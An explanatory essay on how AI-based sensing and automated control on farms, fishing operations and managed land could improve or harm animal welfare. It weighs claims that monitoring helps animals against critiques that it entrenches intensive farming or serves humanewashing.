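# How AI-driven automation of farming, fishing and land use could reshape animal welfare

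## How farms, fishing fleets and land managers use AI

Artificial intelligence on farms, fishing boats and managed land is mostly pattern recognition. Software trained on labelled examples turns photographs, sound recordings or sensor readings into information a manager can act on. Nawaz, Zaheer and colleagues (2025), in *AI in Agriculture*, reviewed more than 200 research works on crops, fisheries and livestock, and similar tasks recur in all three fields. Crop systems detect diseased leaves, or locate weeds and insects in drone images so that a sprayer can treat only the affected plants. In fisheries the software recognizes species, and on fish farms it estimates how much fish a pen holds. Land managers use satellite and drone images to count herds and observe wildlife over large or remote areas.

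Precision livestock farming is the management of farm animals with sensors and software that measure them continuously and either alert a person or act automatically. In *Precision livestock farming*, Berckmans (2026) calls it a management tool, meaning that it should support farmers and veterinarians without replacing them. The field developed because farms became fewer and so much larger that nobody could check every animal each day. Some dairy sites now hold more than 120,000 cows. A commercial house for broilers, which are chickens raised for meat, holds 20,000 to 30,000 birds, according to the University of Georgia (2026).

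### How many animals

Slaughterhouses killed 87.9 billion land animals in 2024, 1.85% more than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87%. The total comes from Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which compiles data from the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO). Most of these animals are chickens. Our World in Data's *How many animals get slaughtered every day* counts more than 200 million chickens killed a day. Ducks come second at 4.2 billion a year, more than pigs, sheep and cattle combined.

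FAO records land animals by number but fish only by weight. According to FAO figures in DevelopmentAid's *SOFIA 2026*, farms produced 103 million tonnes of aquatic animals in 2024, including shellfish, and fishers caught about 92 million tonnes. For 2025, FAO forecast 104.1 million tonnes farmed and 92.9 million caught. The wild catch has stayed between 86 and 94 million tonnes since the late 1980s (Mongabay, *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par*, 2026), so the growth in total production comes from farming. FAO expects the combined total to reach 214 million tonnes by 2034.

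Converting tonnes of fish into numbers of fish requires an estimate of what one fish weighs. In *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually*, Mood, Lara and colleagues (2023) collected typical slaughter weights for each species and divided FAO's tonnages by them. They estimated that 124 billion farmed fish were killed in 2019, with a range of 78 to 171 billion, excluding fish that died during rearing. Applying the same method to recorded catches of wild fish gives an average of 1.1 to 2.2 trillion fish a year for 2000 to 2019, excluding discards and illegal catches. By the central estimate, more than half of the wild fish caught in 2010 were made into fishmeal and oil.

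The numbers for shrimp are larger still and much less certain. Romero Waldhorn and Autric (2022), in *Shrimp*, estimated from 2020 data that people kill 440 billion farmed shrimp a year (range 300 to 620 billion) and that 230 billion are alive on farms at any time. They put the number of wild shrimp killed each year at about 25 trillion (range 6.5 to 66 trillion). Most of that estimate comes from a single species, the akiami paste shrimp, which seldom grows longer than two centimetres. Shrimp farms produced more than twice the tonnage of the wild catch in 2020, according to Fishcount's *Wild caught shrimp numbers*, but by the central estimates fishers killed more than fifty times as many animals. How much these numbers matter for animal welfare depends on whether shrimp can feel, and Romero Waldhorn and Autric acknowledge that the evidence for this is weaker than it is for vertebrates.

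### From sensor to action

In most systems that manage animals, a sensor records a signal, a model converts it into an estimate of something the manager wants to know, and the estimate triggers an alert or a machine. The sensor may be a camera, a microphone, a collar or, in a fish pen, sonar. Dairy farmers, for example, use motion sensors in collars to detect when a cow is in heat. A cow in heat moves two to four times as much as usual and spends 10 to 30% less time ruminating, according to *Advancing precision livestock farming* (Tedeschi, Guarnido-Lopez and colleagues, 2025). Software compares the cow's movement with her normal pattern and alerts the farmer when it is time to inseminate. In a system for pigs made by the company SoundTalks, microphones pick up coughing, software looks for patterns typical of respiratory infection, and an alert gives the building, compartment and pen.

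Bird weight is a good example to follow all the way through, because here the loop can extend from the sensor to the feed.

Farm staff typically weigh about 1% of the birds in a house by hand, which takes labour and may disturb the flock. According to the Foundation for Food & Agriculture Research, which funded the work with McDonald's, researchers at Queen's University Belfast built an alternative that films the birds from above with low-cost cameras under the barn roof. A model then has to estimate weight from the images. In *Application of Supervised Machine Learning Techniques and Digital Image Analysis*, Küçüktopçu, Cemek and colleagues (2025) fitted such a model to birds of known weight, using the number of pixels each bird's body covers and its age in days. The model can then predict the weight of birds that haven't been weighed.

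The number of pixels a chicken fills in an image depends on more than its weight. In *Vision AI-Based Chicken Weight Estimation*, the Thai meat producer CPF tells users of its system to check the accuracy under different lighting, camera angles, housing conditions and animal densities, and to use the results together with actual inspections. The software averages the estimates over the house, plots the growth trend and sends an alert when the trend departs from the plan, and a person then decides what to do.

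In the automatic version, a controller makes that decision. It uses a second model to predict tomorrow's weight from today's weight and feed, then sets the ration that brings the prediction as close as possible to tomorrow's target. If the planned weight for day 21 is 950 grams and the estimate is 1,000, the controller would cut the ration a little. Engineers call this a closed loop because each day's new measurement corrects any error in the previous prediction before the controller recalculates the ration.

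Berckmans reports experiments of this kind with 2,900 broilers, using an automatic scale rather than a camera to weigh them. One group ate freely. The other received a daily ration that kept it on a target growth curve, which was slow at first so that the skeleton could develop before the heavy muscle. The birds followed the target curves with a mean error of 3.7 to 6.0%, and mortality was 1.2%, against 3.1% in the group that ate freely. A caption in the same article gives the reduction in mortality as 4%, which does not fit those figures, so the size of the benefit is unclear. Flock uniformity improved in one trial and worsened in the other. In *Online Growth Control as an Advance in Broiler Farm Management*, Cangar, Aerts and colleagues (2007) noted that such tests had used few animals, in experimental facilities and under "ideal" circumstances. Demmers and colleagues later achieved similar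 control over both broilers and pigs, using a neural network as the predictive model.

Ordinary broiler farms mostly let their birds eat as much as they like. For this reason, the control-engineering article *Broiler FCR Optimization Using Norm Optimal Terminal Iterative Learning Control* dismisses active feed control as impractical and adjusts the temperature of the house instead. (FCR is the feed conversion ratio, the kilograms of feed an animal uses per kilogram of weight it gains.) Farms do ration feed for breeding birds, to protect their fertility. *Precision feeding and precision nutrition* describes a University of Alberta station that identifies each bird, weighs it and feeds it according to the gap between its current and target weight. The station raised feed efficiency by 4.6% and ended the need for the common practice of withholding food on some days, but the equipment is expensive.

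The same control method can follow different growth curves, and people must choose which one to use. The Belgian experiments used a slow start to protect the birds' legs. *Optimizing Feeding Schedule and Live-Weight Prediction for Native Chicken*, a proof of concept from December 2025, sets the daily feed so that the birds reach a chosen weight by the slaughter date. Its feedback control has so far run only in simulation.

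### Advice, control and the unstaffed barn

Systems differ in how much they leave to people, and the commercial picture in 2026 differs with them.

Products that advise a person are on sale for all the main farmed land species. aviNews' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Poultry* lists Birdoo, a camera system that monitors the weight and health of broilers, and SenseHub Poultry, whose wireless sensors send temperature, humidity, carbon dioxide and bird weight to a dashboard. Pig farmers can buy a 3D camera that estimates weight. Berckmans reports an error of 2 to 3.6% for this type of system. Researchers are now developing systems that make suggestions as well as send alerts. *Poultry Farm Intelligence* (2025), for example, includes a recommendation module.

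It is harder to say how many farms use such products. Sengupta, in *Digitalisation revolutionising livestock production*, wrote in October 2026 that AI and robotics were "gradually becoming common tools" in the industry, but the article is a trade magazine's preview of an equipment fair. In a survey of 378 Brazilian dairy farms that Tedeschi and colleagues cite, the most common reason for not investing was that other parts of the farm needed the money (36%), followed by doubt about the return (24%). Research can also take many years to become a commercial product. Researchers showed that a microphone in the feeder pan can measure how much a broiler eats from the sound of its pecking. In 2025, 17 years later by Berckmans's count, a project to turn this into a commercial product was under way.

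Automatic control of a single task is older, and in places it is routine. Electronic controllers have run the heating and ventilation of livestock houses for decades, and milking robots are established but expensive. In broiler houses, fixed and rail-mounted equipment can manage the climate and feed distribution, and find dead birds, according to the University of Tennessee (2024). However, Berckmans observes that equipment companies used to send experts to help farmers set their climate controllers, then cut those jobs to save money, and that the climate in many houses is now controlled less well than it was 20 years ago. He warns that the same could happen when AI climate controllers arrive.

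A site that runs largely without staff would combine many such loops. In *The shape of welfare*, the philosopher Werkheiser describes a progression in which sensor data first go to a manager's phone, then software begins to find correlations and make predictions, and finally the system itself adjusts temperature, light, feed, water and medicine, with much less need for anyone to watch or decide. For land animals, this looks more like where the technology is heading than how farms normally run in 2026. Berckmans's survey of the field describes monitors and controllers for single tasks, but no barn that runs without people. In fish farming, Nawaz and colleagues list management "with minimal human intervention" among the uses researchers are working on. Equipment failure is one practical obstacle. Tedeschi and colleagues warn that a power cut or malfunction could leave animals in prolonged distress,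 and at an empty site nobody would be there to notice.

### What counts as a good life for an animal

Whether these uses of AI help animals depends partly on what counts as welfare. Animal welfare is how well an animal's life goes for the animal, but there are competing accounts of what that involves. Werkheiser takes three from the philosopher Paul Thompson, who groups animal scientists' concerns under body, mind and nature. On the body account, an animal fares well if it is healthy and functions well, which includes growing, avoiding disease and not dying early. On the mind account, welfare depends on feelings such as pain, frustration, stress and pleasure. On the nature account, it depends on whether the animal can live as its kind does, which for a hen includes nesting, perching, flapping its wings and bathing in dust.

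The same living conditions can be good for an animal in some ways and bad in others. A hen outdoors can hunt insects, which suits its nature, but disease and predators put its body at risk. The effect on its mind is mixed, because it can satisfy its curiosity but also has to fear hawks.

Werkheiser then applies the scheme to a chicken house where sensors trigger feeding when a bird is hungry and adjust heat and light when they detect stress. He argues that such a house would doubtless reduce stress, but by making the surroundings more artificial and leaving less room for the birds' natural behaviour. People who agree on every fact about the house could still disagree about whether it is progress or a loss, depending on whether they care most about feelings or natural living. He concludes that disagreement about precision livestock farming is sometimes about concepts rather than evidence.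 That seems right, but it doesn't follow that all the disagreement is conceptual, and he accepts that conditions on many farms are poor enough for some changes to please everyone.

The broiler feeding experiments also gave different results for physical health, feelings and natural living. Physical health improved, with fewer deaths. Sounder legs probably mean less pain, but rationed birds may be hungrier than birds that eat freely, so the net effect on their feelings is uncertain. Controlling feed does not make the birds' lives more natural, for example by giving them somewhere to perch.

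Werkheiser proposes using several measures for each animal rather than looking for a single score. Since the sensors already produce so much data, producers could publish these measures on a radar chart, with conflicting goals on opposite axes, and shoppers or legislators could see how much an improvement on one axis had worsened results on another. He expects that animal rights advocates may see this as a way to excuse killing animals at all, and replies, following Thompson, that how to improve present farms is a separate question that matters to the animals in them. He also expects that producers may fear for their trade secrets, and suggests a voluntary label or compensation.

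In practice, some axes are also harder to fill than others. Farms can already measure weight, coughs and deaths, but feelings are harder to measure. Berckmans describes an algorithm that isolates the part of a pig's heart rate that reflects mental stress. Its output correlated with a stress hormone in the blood at 0.68, but no robust heart-rate sensor for continuous use on livestock has reached the market. A chart drawn from the sensors that farms can buy today would show animals' physical condition in some detail, but people would have to infer their mental states.

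## The case that constant monitoring will improve animals' lives

The argument for constant monitoring starts from how little time workers on large farms have to look at each animal. *A Description of Laying Hen Husbandry and Management Practices in Canada* reports a survey of 65 flocks. In barns with several tiers, hens lived in groups averaging 14,732 birds. One or two workers inspected them, most often for 45 to 60 minutes a day, so one worker spending an hour would have about a quarter of a second for each hen.

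Hens in conventional cages may get even less. According to *Estimating production costs and retail prices in different poultry housing systems*, which uses Japanese farm records, 3.1 workers look after 110,000 caged hens and each works 1.4 hours a day. That comes to 0.14 seconds per hen a day for all the recorded work, and only part of that work is looking at the birds.

Longer inspections would help only to a point, because a sick animal may not look sick. Cattle evolved to hide pain from predators, according to *Pain pathophysiology and pharmacology of cattle*, and a dairy cow can still benefit from hiding it, since a dominant herd mate that notices weakness may keep her from the feed. For respiratory disease in feedlots, the yards where farmers fatten beef cattle, *Determination of Behavioral Changes Associated with Bovine Respiratory Disease in Australian Feedlots* cites estimates for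 diagnosis by eye as low as 61.8% sensitivity and 62.8% specificity, which means staff would miss 38% of sick cattle and wrongly suspect 37% of healthy ones. *Comparison of physiological markers, behavior monitoring, and clinical illness scoring* gives a high specificity, and so fewer false alarms, but it also reports that many sick cattle show no signs.

*The Neuroimmune Interface and Chronic Pain Through the Lens of Production Animals* discusses another explanation for the missed cases. A cat's owner may notice that the cat no longer jumps onto the bench, which can be a sign of arthritis, but a farmer with thousands of animals doesn't know what is normal for each one. If this is the main difficulty, sensors are well suited to it, because software can learn each animal's usual pattern and look for departures from it. Berckmans gives the example of a dairy cow with a sore leg, who shifts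 her weight and arches her back in a way that a camera can measure. When researchers set a separate threshold for each cow instead of one for the whole herd, lameness detection improved by at least ten percentage points.

He also describes a blind test on a pig farm, where SoundTalks microphones recorded coughing but the farmer did not see the alerts. The pigs were already ill when fattening began, and the farmer started treatment ten days later. In a second outbreak, the farmer started treatment five days after the monitor detected the infection. The farmer never noticed a third. The pigs ate much less during each outbreak. The test covered only one farm, and because nobody acted on the alerts, it can't show how much the pigs would have benefited from earlier treatment. The head start is also likely to vary. For respiratory disease in cattle, *Strategies for Bovine Respiratory Disease (BRD)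 Diagnosis and Prognosis* reports that remote monitoring detects illness up to 0.75 days earlier than visual inspection.

### Where the feed energy goes

Earlier treatment is good for a sick animal, but a farmer also has to pay for the microphones. Berckmans argues that monitoring can pay for itself because illness and stress waste feed. He starts from what he calls the fundamental process equation of animal production, which divides the energy in an animal's feed among its uses:

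*Total feed energy = basal and immune + activity + thermoregulation + mental + production*

The basal and immune term covers keeping the organs running and fighting infection. Activity is all movement, from flicking an ear to fighting. Thermoregulation is the energy used to keep body temperature steady, and the mental term is the energy used by emotional states such as frustration and stress. Production is the meat, milk, eggs, fibre or young that the farmer sells, and it gets only the energy left after the body has met its other needs.

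Suppose a pig takes in 100 units of energy and spends 70 on the first four terms, leaving 30 for growth. If early treatment and less fighting save 5 of those 70 units, 35 are left for growth. The farmer gets a sixth more growth from the same feed, and the pig has less illness and fewer injuries. On this account, a farmer who wants to cut feed costs has a reason to remove whatever makes the animal ill, cold, hot or afraid, and sensors show where energy is being lost.

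Berckmans then shows that farms can measure the terms and in some cases reduce them. Measurements in commercial pig houses confirmed that pigs grow more slowly when the temperature leaves their comfort zone. For activity, software that analysed overhead video of pens of ten pigs identified aggressive events with 89% accuracy. In a separate experiment, researchers taught piglets to associate a sound with a sweet reward. After weaning, playing the sound during fights interrupted 74.9% of aggressive actions, even though no reward followed. A system that combined the two methods could break up fights without anyone in the barn.

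The mental term has much weaker support. When researchers startled pigs with a noise, the heart-rate algorithm detected when the noise began, but the mental component did not differ significantly before, during and after it. The component does correlate with a stress hormone, which suggests that it reflects stress. Neither result shows how much feed energy stress uses, and the argument depends on that amount. If stress uses little energy, a farmer could leave pigs frustrated in a bare pen and lose very little growth.

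Berckmans regards walking and play as essential to pigs' health and welfare, and wants to reduce only fighting. But the equation's activity term doesn't distinguish energy used in play from energy used in fighting, and a pig that can barely move also saves energy. Someone has to decide which savings are good for the pig, because the energy budget doesn't show this.

Berckmans also argues that more efficient animals could meet growing global demand without a large increase in their number. He cites projections that demand for animal products may rise by up to 65% by 2050. His argument assumes that efficiency won't itself affect demand, but people may buy more meat if efficiency makes it cheaper.

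### Less handling, individual care and more choice

Supporters expect other benefits from the same equipment, including less handling. A camera can weigh a pig without anyone driving it onto a scale, and a milking robot lets a cow choose when to be milked, which *Human-computer interactions with farm animals* (Neethirajan et al., 2024) says reduces stress.

Monitoring could also let farms adjust the climate to the animals' responses. Berckmans said in a talk, reported in The Poultry Site's *Monitoring Wellbeing of Animals through Precision Livestock Farming* (2015), that precision livestock farming grew out of asking why farms measured temperature and not the animal. Birds can be cold even when a thermostat holds the air at its set point. Chicks give loud, high-pitched calls when they are cold, hungry, thirsty or alone, and soft twitters when warm and in company. The animal behaviour scientist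 Marian Dawkins notes in *Does Smart Farming Improve or Damage Animal Welfare* (2021) that computers can easily tell the two apart. Neethirajan and colleagues add that software could use combined trends in temperature, humidity and ammonia to increase ventilation before the air becomes harmful.

Sensors could also let farmers care for each animal individually. This is already possible for cows and sows, which are large enough to wear tags and valuable enough to justify them, but chickens still get feed, light and medicine set for the average bird. Dawkins compares this approach to precision crop farming, which treats the part of the field that needs it. She hopes that cameras will one day locate an injured bird or a corner where birds are starting to smother one another.

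Treating fewer animals isn't always better for them, though. In a trial at an Oklahoma feedlot, Schupbach, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of a novel bovine respiratory disease prediction technology*, used software to predict on arrival which calves needed a preventive antibiotic. This cut preventive use by 25% compared with dosing every calf, but 52.2% of calves in the software-guided group developed respiratory disease, against 38.2% in the group where every calf got the drug. The change may still have benefited people, because using fewer antibiotics helps slow the spread of resistance.

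Continuous records could supplement brief inspections, since sensors also run at night and throughout a flock's life. Berckmans calls the Welfare Quality protocol, a method for assessing welfare on farms, a gold standard, but says such assessments are too infrequent and expensive to guide daily care. *Integrating physiological indicators and Precision Livestock Farming*, a systematic review, matched 100 studies of the technology to the European Commission's proposed welfare indicators, which include deaths, lameness, injuries and abnormal behaviour. In *Managing Poultry Welfare In A Transitioning World Of Technology*, Smaldon (2019) expects continuous assessment in the poultry industry to reassure consumers as well as warn farmers.

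The most ambitious claim is that computers could give animals more say in how they live. Dawkins defines good welfare as an animal being healthy and having what it wants, and researchers can learn what animals want by watching what they choose and how hard they will work for it. Dairy cows learn to switch on rotating brushes and will push open a heavy gate to reach them. Broilers prefer platforms to bar perches, and the preference grows as they get heavier and find it harder to balance. Scientists used to collect this evidence by watching video, which limited how much they could gather. Computers can track animals' choices day and night as the animals age.

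The equipment can then act on those choices. Dawkins mentions systems in which animals set their own lighting, and Neethirajan and colleagues describe automated dust baths for hens and feeders that encourage pigs to root. Such equipment would partly address Werkheiser's worry that automation leaves less room for natural behaviour. However, Schillings, Bennett and Rose (2021) found in *Exploring the Potential of Precision Livestock Farming Technologies* that tools that could promote positive welfare were generally at earlier stages of development. They judged the technology more promising for reducing disease and injury.

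### Who makes the case

Engineers such as Berckmans developed much of this argument, and some of them have commercial ties. A review that Berckmans co-wrote lists him at both his university and BioRICS, the company he credits for the heart-rate algorithm. Suppliers make the same case to their customers. Fancom, which sells a camera that weighs pigs, promises round-the-clock monitoring of the animals in *New Precision Livestock Farming technology contributes to animal welfare*, which also directs readers to an interview with Berckmans.

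The Chinese company Muyuan, the world's largest pork producer, also relies on AI to strengthen animal welfare and optimize resources, according to Lim's *How pork giant Muyuan Group deploys AI* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence's Potential in Zoo Animal Welfare* lists lower costs, including staff costs, among the main reasons for interest in AI on farms.

Dawkins, an animal welfare scientist, is more cautious. She thinks the technology could turn out well or badly for animals, and that only wide use on commercial farms will show which. Her own project, OPTICFLOCK, uses ordinary closed-circuit cameras to monitor how broiler flocks move and to warn of lameness and infection. Dawkins discloses in *Smart farming & artificial intelligence* that the project has a $271,865 grant from a programme run by McDonald's and the Foundation for Food & Agriculture Research.

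Farmers who get good support from the supplier tend to like the systems, but most of them insist that cameras cannot replace personal contact with the animals. Dawkins wrote in 2021 that many other farmers, especially in poultry, were not yet convinced that expensive equipment would improve their results.

### When better welfare pays

Nearly everyone who makes this case relies on farmers to buy the equipment, and so assumes that what helps animals is usually profitable for farmers. Critics such as the philosopher Bernard Rollin reply that a farm can be productive while its animals fare badly.

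Farmers' and animals' interests are most likely to align on disease and death. A broiler farm with ten houses may produce 3 million birds a year, by Dawkins's figures, so if mortality falls by one percentage point, 30,000 more birds survive to be sold. Uneven growth is also bad for both farmers and birds, because supermarkets often want birds of the same weight and a small bird may struggle to reach the feed and water. Dairy farms adopted health sensors early because a single sick cow noticeably reduces their income.

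The Oklahoma trial gives the premise some of its most direct support. Besides comparing antibiotic programmes, Schupbach and colleagues compared two ways of finding sick animals among 2,542 heifers. Half wore ear tags that measured temperature and activity. Each morning, software listed the animals whose readings stood out from those of their pen mates, and their tags blinked so that staff could find them. Riders checked the other half by eye. Heifers with tags were first treated for respiratory disease on day 16.3 on average, compared with day 20.0 for the others, and had lower fevers when treated. Of the heifers with tags, 0.4% died of the disease without being treated for it, compared with 1.7% of the others.

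The tagged animals also brought in $29.50 more each after the cost of the tags, but this figure excludes labour costs, and the difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.06). Overall, 5.7% of the tagged animals died, compared with 6.7% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Merck, which sells the tags, sponsored the trial and employs several of its authors.

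The premise is much less well supported when an animal is healthy but lacks something it wants. Dawkins suggests that contented animals may have stronger immune systems. People who report being happy tend to have good immune function, and stress impairs immunity in farm animals. If the idea is right, a brush or a better perch might partly pay for itself by reducing disease. She presents this as a hypothesis that urgently needs testing.

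Dawkins says it will take other business models to persuade farmers to use welfare technology that does not pay for itself. Janet Helms, who manages animal health and welfare in McDonald's supply chain, points to one possibility when she calls proof of better welfare "a potential differentiator in a commodity market". Shoppers or restaurant chains would then have to pay for improvements that don't save the farmer money on feed or medicine.

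## The case that automation will entrench intensive farming

Rollin thought that productivity and welfare went together on traditional farms. A sick or injured animal grew slowly, gave less milk or died, and a farmer who packed animals too tightly would lose many of them to disease. Antibiotics and ventilation systems later let animals survive and produce in conditions that would once have killed them. Rollin called these tools "technological sanders" because they let farmers fit square pegs into round holes.

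On this account, antibiotics and fans solved a problem for farmers but only partly helped the animals. A drug can stop an infection from spreading through a crowded barn, but the animals are still crowded. Critics expect AI to have the same effect. Berckmans hopes that farmers will use sensors to remove the causes of illness and stress, but farmers could also use them to limit their losses without removing those causes.

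According to an essay in Noema, farms can crowd more animals into the same space when diseases become rarer and easier to control, and several AI companies advertise this as a benefit. Whether farms do so depends on the economics of crowding. Undark's *AI Won't Fix Animal Agriculture*, an opinion piece by three people from a US animal advocacy group, notes that respiratory illness is common among farmed pigs and that illness and misery don't seem to have limited production much. That supports Rollin's view that high output no longer depends on good welfare. It fits less well with the Noema essay's argument, because if disease has hardly limited production, controlling it better shouldn't let farms expand much.

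Some animal advocates doubt that AI can raise output as much as antibiotics did. Breeding, energy-rich feed and controlled buildings have already pushed growth rates, milk yields and egg production close to the animals' physical limits, and intensive farms can't reduce floor space much further. On this view, AI would add little to production but could let a few workers notice far more.

Farms can still grow without getting more from each animal. *Factory Farming 2.0* (Collectively Gary, 2026) describes a pair of 26-storey buildings in Ezhou, China, that produce 1.2 million pigs a year. They hold about 650,000 pigs at a time, with more than 30,000 automated feeding points and a control room that tracks temperature and humidity. The essay takes its title from a 2025 warning by the Shrimp Welfare Project, a charity, about super-intensive fish and shrimp farms run by AI.

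### Twelve threats

The fullest list of what could go wrong is in *Twelve Threats of Precision Livestock Farming (PLF) for Animal Welfare*, by Tuyttens, Molento and Benaissa (2022). They define a threat as the possibility that something unwanted will happen, and warn that the evidence for the twelve differs considerably. They sort the threats into four groups by how the harm would reach the animals.

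| How the harm arises | Threats |
|---|---|
| Directly | Technical failures; stress or injury from the equipment; poor predictions on farms unlike those used to build the system; measuring what is easy instead of what matters |
| Through the farmer | Too much or too little trust in the system; less time, or less pleasant time, with the animals; loss of skill in caring for them |
| Through housing and management | Housing that suits the sensors rather than the animals; more industrial farming |
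| Through animals' moral status | Wider gaps in concern between species; a stronger tendency to treat animals as instruments; higher consumption of animal products |

Equipment can harm animals in ways its designers don't foresee. In one project, researchers fitted chickens with a tag to track their location. The first version changed the birds' behaviour and later injured them. A new design solved both problems, but red mites colonized the casing, so the birds needed frequent treatment. Tuyttens and colleagues consider direct threats like these the easiest to fix, with lighter devices and longer trials before sale.

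The last of the direct threats matters more for the future of intensive farming. Sensors measure physical health more easily than feelings, so people may come to treat health as the whole of welfare. Close confinement would then look better than it should, because staff can control disease and injury there, while outdoor systems would get little credit for the freedom they give. Farmers already tend to buy technology that serves production. In a study of Italian farms, cited by Tuyttens and colleagues, 48.6% had automated systems to detect when cows were in heat and 0.2% had systems to monitor walking problems. Software that raises an alert only when a cow differs from the herd average will also miss problems that the whole herd shares.

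Automation could make farm animals more afraid of people by changing which jobs farmers do themselves. Machines can take over feeding, milking and observation, which animals tend to like or not to mind. People still have to vaccinate animals, move them and carry out mutilations, because these jobs are harder to automate. Animals would then meet people mainly when something unpleasant was about to happen. A farmer could spend the time saved on friendlier contact, but Tuyttens and colleagues think competition will more often push farms to add animals without adding workers.

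The paper also cites an experiment in which two hours of training chickens greatly changed students' opinions of the birds' intelligence and capacity for emotion. This shows that contact can increase concern, but not that farmers come to care less when they have less contact. The paper also acknowledges that people on broiler farms already have little contact with the birds, which leaves little for automation to reduce.

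The little evidence on trust suggests that farmers ignore monitoring systems more often than they obey them blindly. In one study, dairy farmers checked on the cow after only 21% of disease alerts, and were more likely to do so when there were fewer than 20 alerts a day. In another, 15% of dairy farmers relied entirely on sensors to decide when to inseminate.

Camera monitoring could give producers a reason to keep barns bare. The software has to separate each animal from its background, and straw, platforms and objects to play with all make this harder. A bare barn may also make injuries hurt more. *Why pain in barren farming systems is worse than commonly recognized* (Schuck, 2026) explains that surroundings affect how strong pain is and how long it lasts, partly through the body's own opioids. If so, cameras could help farmers find injuries sooner, but the housing that suits them could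 make each injury more painful.

Cameras and microphones also cost less per animal on a large farm. Several studies have found that farms with bigger herds adopt more of the technology, but this may only be because big farms can afford it, not because the technology made them big. Advocates who are hopeful about AI reply that it could also help cage-free farms and smaller producers, for example by giving them expert advice they could not otherwise get. Tuyttens and colleagues also see this potential, and recommend developing systems for small and outdoor farms and basing housing requirements on the animals' needs.

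The final group of threats concerns how society regards animals. The proposed mechanism is a loop in which efficient farms make meat cheaper, people eat more of it, eating it lowers their concern for animals, and lower concern permits still more intensive farming. As evidence that eating meat lowers concern, Tuyttens and colleagues cite an experiment in which half the participants ate a meat snack and half ate a plant-based one. Shortly afterwards, those who had eaten meat rated cows as less deserving of moral concern and selected fewer species they felt concern for from a list of 27. An effect minutes after a snack is weak evidence for a change across a whole society, and Tuyttens and colleagues knew of no study of how precision livestock farming affects public attitudes.

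### Detecting pain or preventing it

In *Facing the pain* (*AI and Ethics*, 2026), Leonie Bossert, an ethicist at the University of Vienna, and a co-author make a more specific objection about automated pain detection, in which software looks for signs of pain in an animal's face, gait, posture or calls. According to Payne's *AI Is Coming to Factory Farms* (2026), they argue that people already understand many of the causes of pain on farms, including disease, poor housing, painful routine procedures, bad handling and giving birth. Nobody needs an advanced algorithm to recognize these causes, they argue, so resources should go to preventing pain and not only to detecting it afterwards.

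This is hard to answer for routine procedures. A farmer who castrates piglets without pain relief already knows that it hurts, so a camera adds nothing. Disease is different, because a farmer may know what pneumonia does to pigs but not which of a thousand pigs has it.

Optimists reply that sensors can notice what people miss. This argument is strongest for disease, since feedlot staff overlook many sick cattle. *Pain Management in Farm Animals*, a 2021 review, reports that veterinarians widely fail both to recognize pain and to treat it. The failure to treat it is closer to Bossert's point, because an alert doesn't help an animal unless someone acts on it.

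Bossert's argument would be stronger with evidence that detection displaces prevention, for instance that farms buy cameras with money they would have spent on better flooring. Detection can also help prevention, because records of lameness could show which floors injure the most cows. Bossert would accept a system that gave early warnings and left the diagnosis to a trained veterinarian. But she and her co-author worry that development will follow the industry's interests instead, and she expects pain detection to make farms "more profitable and more efficient".

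Another paper, summarized in Faunalytics' *Automated Pain Detection In Farmed Animals*, argues that pain is subjective, so no set of measurements can capture it completely. That is a good reason not to treat a pain score as conclusive. But it applies equally to a veterinarian judging by eye, so it doesn't favour the older method.

### Monitoring as public relations

Jeff Sebo, a professor of environmental studies at New York University, told Payne that caring for animals requires limiting their bad experiences and also giving them opportunities for good experiences, choices of their own and social relationships. A farm could therefore treat every detected pain promptly and still give its pigs few of these opportunities. Sebo worries that producers could use the technology to "humanewash" such a farm, marketing it as friendly to animals while continuing to confine and slaughter them in vast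 numbers.

The opinion piece in Undark adds that the meat industry has plenty of room to exaggerate because there is no universal standard for assessing welfare. It predicts that once emotion-monitoring systems are commercially available, companies will promote them as a way to maximize animals' "happiness", even when the animals are kept in tiny crates.

Species Unite's *AI robots will be in charge of animal welfare*, published in November 2026, reports on robots that monitor millions of pigs for China's biggest pork producer. Their maker calls them "senior veterinarians", but an advocate who saw the system said it tracked the pigs' health, not their welfare. Someone who defines welfare as bodily health could reasonably call this welfare monitoring, but shoppers who read "welfare" on a label may well imagine something more.

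Defenders of monitoring can reply that a misleading advertisement doesn't cancel the benefit to a pig that gets treated earlier. Sebo's concern is that reassured shoppers might later stop supporting stricter laws or keep buying meat they would otherwise have given up. Records can also embarrass a producer, and Tuyttens and colleagues suggest that some farmers may avoid welfare monitoring because it could expose them to scrutiny and inspection. But a company that alone controls the records can publish the flattering ones and withhold the rest.

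### Lock-in and the choice to refuse

Automation could also entrench intensive farming by making it expensive to change course. In February 2026, the International Panel of Experts on Sustainable Food Systems (IPES-Food), a Brussels-based think tank, made this argument about agriculture in general. Its report, whose summary appears in IDEASS's *Head in the Cloud* (2026), concludes that large technology and agribusiness companies are locking farming into "high-cost, high-energy, and high-input pathways". Farmers lose control over their data and leave more decisions to distant algorithms. In *Big Tech leave poor farmers sidelined in AI revolution*, lead author Lim Li Ching blames expensive proprietary tools that depend on subscriptions and constant connectivity.

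The report offers only indirect evidence about animals. Its case studies cover soil health, crop pests and seeds, according to the European Commission's outline, Knowledge4Policy's *Head In The Cloud* (2026). Tuyttens and colleagues describe how a similar process could work on livestock farms. A farmer who has invested in automation may need a larger herd to pay for it. Further industrialization takes capital that often only retailers or integrators (companies that control several stages of production) can supply, and these firms can then dictate how the farmer keeps the animals. A farmer in debt for equipment designed around one kind of barn would also find it costly to switch to another.

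Optimists answer that without these tools the farms would stay open, and the animals would have the same illnesses with less chance of anyone noticing. Aaron Boddy, a co-founder of the Shrimp Welfare Project, takes this view. Collectively Gary quotes him as saying that intensification through AI "just seems unavoidable", but that the same technology could monitor shrimp individually and improve their welfare if advocates engage with it in the right way.

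Collectively Gary, an advocate who writes under that name, objects that "unavoidable" is a claim about who has power, not a finding. The main example in Collectively Gary's essay is Frontier Husbandry, a non-profit that is hiring staff to run a commercial broiler farm. Donors will pay for failed experiments that an ordinary producer would not risk, so in Collectively Gary's view they are subsidizing the industry's next generation of technology. The essay proposes a "durability test" for such projects: whether they make the industries that exploit animals more or less durable, regardless of whether they reduce suffering inside them.

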